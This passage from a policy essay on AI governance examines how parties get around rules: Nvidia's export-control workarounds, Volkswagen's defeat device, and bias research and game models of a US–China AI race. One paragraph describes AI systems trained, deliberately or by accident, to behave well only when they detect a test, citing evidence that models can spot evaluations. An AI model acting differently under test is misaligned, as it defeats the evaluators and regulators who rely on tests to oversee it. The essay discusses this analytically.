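| **A100** | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| **A800** | 4,992 | 400 | Free | Licence |
| **H100** | 15,832 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| **H800** | 15,832 | 400 | Free | Licence |
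| **H20** | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Free |

The H20 could also move data to and from its memory faster than the H100. This speed matters a good deal for running a trained model, but neither rule covered it. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, had warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off and the chip still enabled China to do AI, she would control it the very next day. The government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025.

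Meanwhile, the Bureau had turned to the supply chain. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes. In January 2025 it required foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, to do more to check what they were making and for whom. Political decisions then loosened some of the limits that Nvidia had worked around. In August 2025 the government agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in January 2026 it opened case-by-case licensing for chips as powerful as the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100.

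Nvidia's conduct is hard to call cheating, since it sold the chips openly and a threshold encourages companies to sell whatever falls below it. The revised rule still left Chinese buyers with a much worse chip for training, because the H20 has only about 15 per cent of the H100's processing power. The A800 and H800 are better examples of how a rule can miss its purpose, because they kept all of the processing power that the rule measured.

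### Concealing a breach

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official American emissions test but polluted heavily on the road. The limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams a mile. In a study published in 2014, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them in ordinary conditions. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met it in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit, so it was possible to meet it on the road.

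Volkswagen had installed software that used signals such as steering, speed and air pressure to detect when a car was being tested. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and reduced them at other times. Running them fully all the time would have worn out parts sooner or used more fluid and fuel, making the cars less attractive to buyers. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

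The fraud lasted about six years in the United States, and the official test did not reveal it. After the road results came out, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a recall that did not solve the problem. California's regulator kept testing, and American officials refused to approve the next year's models. In August 2015 an employee told the California regulator about the software, against instructions, and the company formally admitted it the next month. In 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, on top of much larger sums to compensate owners and repair the damage.

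AI developers could cheat in the same way by training a system to behave well whenever its inputs look like a test. They might also produce such a system by accident. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading language models could tell transcripts of tests from those of ordinary use at rates well above chance, though less reliably than people. A regulator that found Volkswagen's software could prove that someone had written it, but might be unable to prove that anyone had deliberately trained an AI model to behave differently under test.

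### Leaving the rule's territory

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in May 2023 that the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, then withdrew the remark within days. A threat to leave can weaken a rule even if the company stays, because its departure would take away jobs and access to the product.

The October 2023 rule restricted chip exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly mention renting. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could apparently rent time on them elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips. There was also confusion over whether sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a licence. The Bureau confirmed on 31 May 2026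 that they did, but officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau released a rule on remote access that took effect three days later. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. National Law Review estimates that 758 H100s would exceed the limit. Data centres that share computing work count together, which makes it harder to split a large cluster into several small ones on paper. Sellers must find out who owns the data centre's customers, so that a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary. If the data centre will not answer, the Bureau presumes that the seller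 knew it was over the limit.

The same rule tightens controls on chips that foundries make for Chinese designers and requires licences for many shipments to Brazil and the four South-East Asian countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that data centres already providing the restricted service have 90 days to obtain a licence. But the rule does not cover computing power rented from data centres inside the United States. A Chinese company might also rent smaller amounts from many unconnected centres abroad, although it would struggle to train one large model that way.

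Some of this activity may not have been gaming. The Bureau now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited some remote access, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official guidance that providing computational capacity fell outside the export regulations. A company that relied on that guidance was doing what the regulator had said was allowed.

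### The replies and their costs

Governments imposed both the chip controls and the emissions standard, so these cases are evidence against rules in general more than against cooperative rules in particular. But cooperative governance has two extra weaknesses. The parties get more influence over the first draft, and they may have to agree to any later fix. The Bureau could rewrite its chip rules without China's consent, whereas a treaty amendment normally binds only the states that accept it.

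Defenders answer that companies sometimes want to be bound. A developer that would like to spend more on safety may fear losing customers to one that does not, and a law that binds both removes that fear. Anthropic's support for Public First is consistent with this. It is also consistent with Stigler's view, because rules can hurt rivals more than their supporters. A requirement that costs every developer $50 million a year takes 1 per cent of revenue from a company with annual revenue of $5 billion, but half from one with $100 million. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described alliances between self-interested and principled supporters of a rule as "bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that gain when a town bans Sunday alcohol sales. A mixed motive does not make a rule bad, but regulators should check whether the rule would also constrain the company asking for it.

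Regulators can revise a rule to close a loophole once somebody has found it. This worked for the chip controls, but slowly. The A800 appeared in about a month, while the Bureau took a year to respond. Frequent revision also makes investment risky. When the H20 suddenly needed a licence, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use.

A rule can state its purpose as well as a threshold. American law already banned "defeat devices" that weaken emission controls in normal driving, so Volkswagen's cars were illegal even though they passed the test. A similar clause in the chip rules might have covered the A800 from the start. But under such a clause, companies cannot be sure in advance what a regulator or court will decide the purpose requires, and this discretion gives them something new to lobby over.

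Unannounced tests address Goodhart's problem more directly. If the regulator in the earlier example used new questions that drilling did not help with, the developers with 20 and 40 hours would fail unless they did more real safety work. The regulator would need its own experts, access to the systems and a steady supply of questions that had not leaked. It would also have to make its tests hard to distinguish from ordinary use, and the Needham results suggest this will be difficult.

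Liability makes a company pay for harm even if it followed the rules, so it has less to gain from a loophole. If a shortcut saves $1 billion and regulators catch one such shortcut in ten, the penalty must exceed $10 billion to deter it. Courts also act after the harm is done, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Whistleblowers can reveal a problem earlier, and a 2025 California law protects some employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers. The Volkswagen case is only modestly encouraging, because the employee spoke up after outsiders had already found the pollution. Protecting whistleblowers can also lead to mistaken reports and leaks of secrets that a company has good reason to keep.

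Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite combined several of these ideas in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They picture enforcement as a pyramid, in which a regulator starts with persuasion, moves up through warnings and fines if a company does not cooperate, and can finally withdraw its licence. Honest companies get a cheap and flexible regime, while the others know that evasion will bring harsher treatment. Companies may even write their own detailed rules if the regulator approves and enforces them. To guard against capture, Ayres and Braithwaite would give public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations and the power to bring cases themselves.

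This probably suits frontier AI better than a fixed list of thresholds, since there are few companies to watch and the technology changes quickly. It costs more to run, and the public interest groups need money and expertise, or they too may become dependent on the industry. The regulator must also be willing to use the penalties at the top of the pyramid, which could be hard against a company whose systems the government relies on. A gradual approach also offers little protection if the first serious violation causes a catastrophe. States hold no licence that could be revoked, so the other parties to an agreement would have to impose the harshest penalty themselves.

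## The case that group loyalty blocks agreements that would pay

Penalties and better drafting help only once the parties have agreed to something. Other sceptics expect tribalism, the refusal of good terms because of who offers them, to prevent many agreements from being reached.

Both of the earlier sceptical cases assume that the parties judge their own interests well, so inspections or fines can change what they do. People acting from group loyalty may not respond to incentives in the same way. *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* defines parochial altruism as a willingness to accept a personal loss to favour one's own group over another. A person with that motive may knowingly accept a worse result. Others want the best result for themselves but misjudge the offer or the people making it. Both differ from worry about relative gains, which a government can have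 while judging a deal accurately.

In the Stag Hunt described earlier, restraint was worthwhile for A only if A thought B was more than 50% likely to show restraint. Suppose A's dislike of B lowers that estimate to 25%, although B has done nothing to deserve it. A then defects, and would choose restraint only if the reward for joint restraint rose from 3 to more than 5. A large enough reward could still work, but A would have to believe it was real, and people who distrust a rival tend to distrust the rival's promises.

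### Groups that mean nothing

Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, wanted to find out how little it takes for people to favour their own group. In experiments he and his colleagues published in 1971, 64 schoolboys aged 14 and 15 estimated how many dots they saw on a screen. The researchers told each boy that his estimates determined his group, such as those who guessed high or those who guessed low, but they assigned the groups at random. Each boy then divided small sums of money between two others, knowing only their code numbers and groups, and could give nothing to himself. When the two recipients were from different groups, most boys gave more to the one from their own.

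A second experiment grouped 48 boys by their supposed preference for the painter Klee or Kandinsky. In one set of choices, the options ranged from 7 points for a boy's own group and 1 for the other to 19 for his own and 25 for the other. The last option gave his group the most points but left it behind the other group. The boys' choices fell well short of that option. Fairness could explain some of this, since the middle option gave 13 to each group, but comparisons with other sets of choices showed that the boys also favoured keeping their group ahead, even when that meant fewer points for it.

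The stakes were tiny, and nobody had to live with the results. Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues later offered a more self-interested explanation, that people favour their group because they expect its members to favour them in return. In a 1993 experiment, the favouritism largely disappeared when participants knew that their own payment did not depend on anyone in their group. A meta-analysis by Daniel Balliet and colleagues, cited in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* (Hughes and Stewart, 2025), attributed discrimination in cooperative settings to favouring one's own group rather than hostility towards the other. That is fairly encouraging, because people who merely favour their own side can still accept a deal that is good for both.

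Real enemies are harder to reconcile. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, matched football fans and party supporters with groups they liked or disliked to varying degrees. Hostility also affected their choices, depending on how strong the enmity was and whether the conflict was about morality. According to Hughes and Stewart's summary, people were more likely to act on hostility when they could hurt the other group by withholding money than when they had to harm it actively. Refusing a treaty is more like withholding a benefit than attacking someone, so this finding suggests that hostility will make treaties harder to negotiate.

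### Who makes the offer

In the 1980s Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and their colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for drastic cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons, changing only its supposed author. When they attributed it to Ronald Reagan, 90 per cent of respondents thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States. The figure was 80 per cent for unnamed policy analysts and 44 per cent for Mikhail Gorbachev. Ross and Stillinger called this effect reactive devaluation, meaning that people value a proposal less because an adversary offers it.

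Some of this may be sensible. Suppose an American cannot judge a complicated treaty and thinks it equally likely to help or harm her country. She believes there is a 90 per cent chance that Moscow would offer the treaty if it harmed the United States, and a 30 per cent chance if it helped. Once she learns that Moscow proposed it, the chance that it helps falls from 50 to 25 per cent. She can reach that conclusion without hostility, simply by believing that Moscow acts in its own interest. If most people reason this way, clear terms and independent advice should reassure them considerably.

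Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, found the same pattern in an ongoing conflict. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when told it was Palestinian. In another study, both Jewish and Arab Israelis rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. Jewish hawks also disliked a proposal they believed came from their own, dovish government, while Jewish doves did not. Group loyalty can therefore divide people within one country, which matters to any leader who needs domestic support for a treaty.

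Ross and his colleagues also studied a dispute at Stanford University over its investments in apartheid South Africa. Students valued a divestment plan more when it was hypothetical than after the university proposed it. An offer may therefore lose some of its appeal because the other side is willing to make it.

These experiments measured opinions, not the decisions of officials who had read a treaty and would be held accountable for rejecting it. Arguments can also persuade people whose party leader disagrees with them. In a large experiment published in 2023 by Ben Tappin and colleagues, American partisans heard arguments on many policy issues and were sometimes also told that their own party's leader took the opposite view. The arguments persuaded them about as much either way.

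### What people think drives the other side

Part of the distrust may come from a mistake about motives. In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) asked people in two conflicts why each side fought. In the table, "love" means love for one's own group, and "hate" means hatred of the other group. The American scale ran from 1 to 7 and the others from 1 to 4.

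| Respondents | Own side: love | Own side: hate | Other side: love | Other side: hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **285 US Democrats and Republicans** | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| **497 Israelis** | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| **1,266 Palestinians** | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

Each group thought love mattered more on its own side and hate mattered more on the other. The Palestinians reported almost as much hate as love on their own side, so the gap between the love and hate people see in their own group varies a good deal.

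In another sample of 498 Israelis, those who showed this bias more strongly were less willing to negotiate (a correlation of −0.23) and less willing to vote for a peace deal (−0.15). These links are real but weak, with the bias accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in willingness to negotiate and 2 per cent in voting. We also cannot tell from a correlation whether the bias causes the reluctance or the reverse.

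In the last study, Waytz and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by offering some of 331 American partisans the chance of a $12 bonus for judging the other party's motives accurately. Without the bonus, partisans rated the other party's motives at 5.27 for hate and 3.89 for love. With it, the ratings were 4.35 for hate and 4.70 for love, so the bias reversed. Those offered the bonus were also slightly more optimistic about reaching a political settlement (3.52 against 3.14 on a seven-point scale). But the bonus did not significantly increase, in the statistical sense, their willingness to negotiate or their belief that both parties could gain.

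That weakens the study as evidence for a remedy. Participants had been told that the researchers would compare their answers with the other party's, so some may have predicted how their opponents would describe themselves. About 80 per cent of the sample were Democrats, and Waytz and colleagues caution that payments might work less well in violent conflicts.

Hughes and Stewart found the same basic pattern in samples of 635 and 641 American partisans, and again three months later in 500 people from the second sample. They did not preregister the work or test incentives. People who felt more threatened by the other party judged its motives more harshly, but did not judge their own party's more kindly.

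### The audience at home

Even two leaders who trust each other may be unable to make a deal. In 1988, the American political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains both with a foreign counterpart and with legislators, ministries, interest groups and voters at home. Putnam called the range of deals that a home audience would accept its "win-set". An agreement is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap.

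Suppose an AI agreement creates benefits worth 100. The American audience insists on at least 40 and the Chinese audience on at least 45, so any American share from 40 to 55 would satisfy both. Now suppose each audience values its own share at 10 less because the rival supports the deal. The United States then needs at least 50 and China at least 55, which adds up to 105, so no division of 100 satisfies both. Raising the benefits to 105 would be just enough for a deal, but the increase may not help if a larger offer makes each audience more suspicious.

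Putnam distinguished a leader who breaks an agreement by choice from one who cannot get it approved at home. Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 with 48 votes for and 51 against, far short of the two-thirds majority it needed. A Chinese leader faces no such vote but must still satisfy the party, the armed forces and, to some extent, a nationalist public.

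When the public is suspicious, some leaders can also win support for an agreement more easily than others. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks reported in 2019 that Americans in a survey experiment judged a conciliatory policy more favourably when it came from a hawkish president. This fits what Maoz and colleagues found among Israeli hawks. It also suggests that Trump could win support for an AI agreement that the same voters would reject from a Democrat, though it does not show that he would want one.

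### Traps and races

Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". When the two governments met in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls.

This looks like reactive devaluation, but Beijing also had good grounds for suspicion. The United States was already restricting China's access to advanced chips, and a country that is behind has reason to examine any proposal to freeze capabilities at their current level. Sullivan's further explanation was that Chinese officials saw AI mainly as something to spread through their economy, so they found the talk of extreme risks abstract. Despite the suspicion, the two sides agreed later that year to keep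 AI out of nuclear command.

American suspicion follows a similar pattern. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Los Angeles Times that people in the American AI world struggle to believe that China is not also focused on AGI, and wonder whether its emphasis on practical applications hides a secret programme. If they assume it does, they will take China's statements as confirmation whether it says it is racing or denies it. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, had better reasons for doubt. He pointed to Chinese laboratory leaders who openly complained about a shortage of computing power, and took this to mean that China had fallen behind against its wishes.

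Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an "AI race" could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it makes caution look like surrender, discourages cooperation on safety and may provoke the race it describes. In a 2025 paper, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese state race to superintelligence, and that American companies and officials were using the idea to resist regulation. On the other side, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the head of Alibaba's announcement of a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment, though one company's plan does not establish what the Chinese state intends.

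Neither paper on race rhetoric measured how much the rhetoric makes people reject agreements. Hughes and Stewart found a link between feeling threatened and assuming the worst of opponents, which gives some indirect support to the idea that it does. The rhetoric has had influence in Washington. Before Trump's 2026 visit to China, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with Beijing on AI governance, because they saw a winner-take-all race. The two governments still announced a dialogue that September.

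### What voters say they want

Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, which is not what one would expect if group loyalty ruled out restraint. In a Pew survey in February 2026, 63 per cent held that view and 2 per cent said AI was advancing too slowly. Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for that position and two of the paper's seven authors work there, but Roussel and colleagues report that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the result.

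The parties also differ less on AI regulation than on many other issues. In a spring 2025 survey of Americans by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. About four in five respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many voters evidently want both safety rules and a lead over other countries, and an agreement with China might force them to choose.

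Poll results about China itself are more mixed. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found in 2025 that 53 per cent of Americans favoured friendly cooperation and engagement with China, up from 40 per cent a year earlier. That question was not about AI, and general polls do not show how support would change once voters heard that Xi had endorsed a particular treaty. Pollsters could find out by repeating Stillinger's experiment with an AI agreement.

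Chinese data are weaker. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. The Chinese sample was more urban, educated and affluent than the country's population, and people may be reluctant to disagree with official policy. Liking AI products is also a poor guide to whether someone would accept limits on superintelligence.

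The clearest vote in Congress came on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Supporters of the moratorium had argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies and help China. Too few senators agreed, and those who disagreed included Republicans worried about children, artists and states' rights. The margin exaggerates the agreement, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, voted to remove it once he had lost. The vote also didn't require anyone to give up an advantage over China, since it left states free to regulate and imposed no limit on AI development. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, so neither the vote nor public opinion settled the matter.

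American voters would probably give a president more room for restraint on AI than talk of a race implies. It is less clear whether they would still do so if the restraint were part of a treaty with China.

### Changing the messenger or moving first

If people reject an offer because of who makes it, a neutral party could make it instead. Stillinger's survey gives this idea its best direct support, because respondents favored a proposal credited to unnamed analysts almost as much as one credited to Reagan, and far more than one credited to Gorbachev. Real mediators have a more mixed record. A trusted mediator helped Argentina and Chile settle their dispute over islands in the Beagle Channel, but so did a change of government in Argentina. The two countries nearly went to war in 1978, after Argentina had rejected an arbitration award. Both were largely Catholic and accepted the Pope as mediator.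 Chile agreed to his 1980 proposal, but Argentina settled only in 1984, after its military government had fallen, and about four-fifths of voters in a referendum there approved the treaty.

A mediator in AI talks between the United States and China would need similar standing with both governments. The United Nations is unlikely to have that while an American president dismisses its kind of rule-making as "globalist". A third country with close ties to both, such as Singapore, might do better.

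Joint scientific findings might make the source matter less by giving both sides the same facts. In 1958 Soviet and Western experts met in Geneva and agreed on a network of 160 to 170 land stations to detect nuclear tests. New American data then suggested that underground tests would be harder to detect than the experts had thought. The experts had narrowed the dispute, but the governments argued for years over inspections, and the 1963 test ban left out underground tests. In AI, Chinese and Western researchers have issued joint statements on dangerous capabilities since 2023, but it is hard to point to a government that changed its policy because of them.

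Dan Kahan and colleagues found in 2011 that Americans were more likely to regard a scientist as an expert when his conclusions fit their cultural outlook. A joint panel would probably have the most influence if each country chose members its own sceptics already respected.

A third approach relies on actions. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", or GRIT. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to respond, without requiring a promise first. It keeps enough strength to defend itself, and makes larger concessions only if the other side reciprocates. In the 1970s Svenn Lindskold and colleagues tested parts of GRIT in laboratory games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players generally cooperated more with an opponent who announced conciliatory moves and then made them. The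 players were students competing for small stakes, usually against a programmed strategy.

The best-known historical case is from June 1963, when John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained. Soviet newspapers printed his speech in full, and within two months the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed the test ban. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated this as a trial of Osgood's approach, but it was a poor one because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments and the talks on testing had already gone on for years.

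Gorbachev had less success when he stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985. American officials largely dismissed the move as propaganda and kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. An adversary can devalue an action as easily as a proposal, particularly if it thinks the action requires little sacrifice.

A first step in AI would also be harder to verify than a halt to nuclear testing, because foreign seismometers can detect most underground tests but not the training of a model. A government that wanted to try GRIT would do better to start with a step its rival could check, such as letting foreign experts test a model's safeguards. The step should also be one that would do the government little harm if its rival did not reciprocate.

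## The reply that restraint can serve each side's own interest

One reply to the sceptics is that even selfish states can benefit from restraint. Suppose Washington and Beijing care only about themselves. If the winner of the AI race might lose control of its system and cause a catastrophe in both countries, each government has to weigh that danger against the benefits of winning. If the danger is large enough, each does better by holding back as long as the other does too.

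*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, gives a short model of this argument. It is partly a response to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that the winner takes everything and "there is no pause button".

### When the danger outweighs the prize

In the model, two states each choose whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it wins for certain, and if both build, each has an even chance of winning. Winning is worth *W*, losing is worth −*W*, and a catastrophe is worth *D*, which is negative. Here *p*, which stood for trust earlier, is the chance that the winner's system escapes control. Only the winner's system matters, because the essay assumes that the first superintelligence can prevent or defeat any later one.

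A state that builds alone therefore gets (1 − *p*)*W* + *pD* on average, while its restrained rival gets −(1 − *p*)*W* + *pD*. If both build, the chances of winning and losing cancel out and each gets *pD*. Building alone beats joint restraint only if (1 − *p*)*W* is larger than *p*|*D*|, where |*D*| is the size of the catastrophe without its minus sign. That is true when *p* is below a threshold:

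*p\** = *W* / (*W* + |*D*|)

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma below the threshold and a Stag Hunt above it. If *W* is 10 and *D* is −90, the threshold is 10 divided by 100, or 10 per cent.

| A state's payoff | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **It builds, rival holds back (temptation)** | 5 | −10 |
| **Both hold back (reward)** | 0 | 0 |
| **Both build (punishment)** | −4.5 | −18 |
| **It holds back, rival builds (sucker's payoff)** | −14 | −26 |

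A state gains by building while its rival holds back if the risk is 5 per cent, but loses 10 if the risk is 20 per cent. At either level of risk, it should build if its rival is building.

The threshold depends only on how bad the catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. Ash's view that an agreement would need a risk well above 50 per cent is roughly right only if the two are equal in size. If the catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1 per cent. The essay treats a ratio of nine as conservative, since a catastrophe means a complete loss of human control and probably extinction.

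The fear of losing does not affect the threshold. Under joint restraint nobody builds, so nobody loses, and a state considering breaking the agreement compares restraint only with winning. The result differs in the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues because one of its two countries always ends up with AGI, so the gap between winning and losing always matters. The result therefore depends heavily on whether restraint means building nothing or only building more slowly. Another RAND paper, Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

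An agreement also benefits neither side if both would mind losing only a little. Suppose losing is worth 0 instead of −10. Both states then prefer a race to joint restraint when *p* is below about 5 per cent, because each has an even chance of winning the prize and little to fear.

### How much trust restraint needs

As in the earlier Stag Hunt, a state's best choice above the threshold depends on *q*, the probability it assigns to its rival holding back. The essay does not work out how high *q* must be for restraint to be the better choice, but the minimum can be calculated from its model.

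Building improves a state's position against its rival by (1 − *p*)*W*, whatever the rival does. It turns a draw into a win if the rival holds back, and a certain loss into an even chance of winning if the rival builds. Building adds the danger *p*|*D*| only if the rival holds back, because the danger already exists if the rival builds. Restraint is therefore the better choice when *q*, the probability that the rival holds back, is greater than (1 − *p*)*W* / (*p*|*D*|).

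| Risk of losing control (*p*) | Trust needed (*q*) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

Just above the threshold, an agreement is possible in theory, but each side must be nearly certain that the other will hold back. This may help explain why people who take the danger seriously still build advanced AI. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and at 12 per cent a developer with these payoffs would race unless it was at least 81 per cent confident that its rival would hold back.

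*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials could reason like those in the Cold War who said "Better dead than Red", meaning that defeat was worse than the risk of nuclear war. If losing to the rival is as bad as the catastrophe itself (−90), the threshold stays at 10 per cent, but the trust needed at a risk of 20 per cent rises from 44 to 80 per cent.

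Restraint becomes much easier if the model instead assumes that a second system would add its own danger even after the first had arrived. With a 20 per cent risk from each, a race would end in catastrophe 36 per cent of the time. A state whose rival builds would then get −26 by holding back and −32.4 by joining in, so it should hold back whatever the rival does. With these payoffs, that is true whenever the risk from each system is above about 11 per cent. It therefore matters whether the first superintelligence would prevent all later ones, and nobody can say with much confidence.

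### A leader and a laggard

The states in the essay are equally matched. Roussel and colleagues model two states, allow one to be ahead, and ask when each would choose to pause. A pause in their model is a temporary halt to make development as safe as possible, after which one of the states still wins.

The capability gap determines each state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, is measured on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Technological uncertainty is doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, and the greater it is, the less a given lead matters.

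Roussel and colleagues assume that a racing state has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and that a pausing state has none. They base the 15 per cent on surveys of researchers, including one of more than 2,700 people in which 38 to 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Racing is also faster, so with two equal states and low uncertainty, a state that races while the other pauses wins about 82 per cent of the time.

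Four outcomes are possible. The ranges of *C* below come from putting numbers into the paper's formulas, with a winner-takes-all prize and low uncertainty.

| Outcome | What the states do | Equal states | Leader has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preemption** | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.0 |
| **Trust** | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
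| **Subversion** | Leader pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| **Safe Harmony** | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

States have more reason to race when they are nearly level, because a sprint is then most likely to change the result. This makes a pause between the United States and China harder to achieve, since the Chinese laboratories are not far behind. But a large American lead would not solve the problem. The leader could pause without losing much, but the laggard would have little chance of winning unless it took risks. At a cost of 2, equal states could agree to pause if they trusted each other, but a state with only a 10 per cent chance of winning would race even if the leader had already stopped.

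Equal states can agree to pause more easily when the winner's advantage is smaller or the technology is more uncertain. Cutting the advantage from 1 to 0.7, or doubling the uncertainty, lowers the threshold of catastrophic harm at which they can agree from 1.6 to about 0.8. But the assumption that a pause removes all danger is generous. If a pausing state still had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.0.

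Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited", but they expect it to grow as governments come to see losing control as more damaging. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, the national AI safety institutes that followed, and Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend among governments is less steady than they suggest. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Neither fact affects the algebra, but both are reasons for some caution about the 15 per cent and the optimistic reading of recent politics.

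### The case for racing turned against itself

These models depend on an estimate of the risk. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to avoid needing one by accepting the assumptions of people who support an American race to superintelligence. These supporters believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes this should also expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

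If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished. The United States could avoid that danger if China did not understand the stakes, but then China would not be racing and there would be no need to beat it. Secrecy might also prevent an attack, but a project this large probably would not stay secret. Or China might hold back because it thought it could still win, but the race would then be too close for either side to spare time for safety. Spying does not easily solve the problem, because the American lead disappears if China can steal the research, and China has more reason to use force if it cannot.

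The same belief makes loss of control more likely. A decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in ability, because gradual improvement would give other states time to catch up or intervene. Methods of control are also most likely to fail during a sudden jump. Even a system that stayed under control would give a few officials or executives overwhelming power over their own country, which would conflict with the race's aim of protecting democracy.

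The argument is strong against someone who holds both beliefs but weaker against others. If James Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, there is less reason to race for military dominance, but China also has less reason to attack. A government that only wants a commercial lead could accept everything Katzke and Futerman say and still pursue one.

They conclude that the race is a Stag Hunt, and that a state needs only limited confidence in its rival because joint restraint is so much better than a race. In their example, a state gets 10 for joint restraint, 2 for building alone, 1 for a race and 0 for holding back alone, so restraint is the better choice if the rival is more than 11 per cent likely to restrain itself. But they also say a state would regard being at a rival's mercy as one of the worst possible results. If holding back alone is worth −10 instead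 of 0, the likelihood needed rises to 58 per cent. Imperfect verification could still be enough, but it would have to be much better than their example requires.

Another of their examples shows why even a state that fears extinction might build. In it, the United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its system would escape control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not, which would be equally disastrous. A government concerned only with survival would therefore build. It would choose not to if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese system to below 10 per cent, which is a more modest goal than eliminating that chance.

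### Dangers that remain after a safe win

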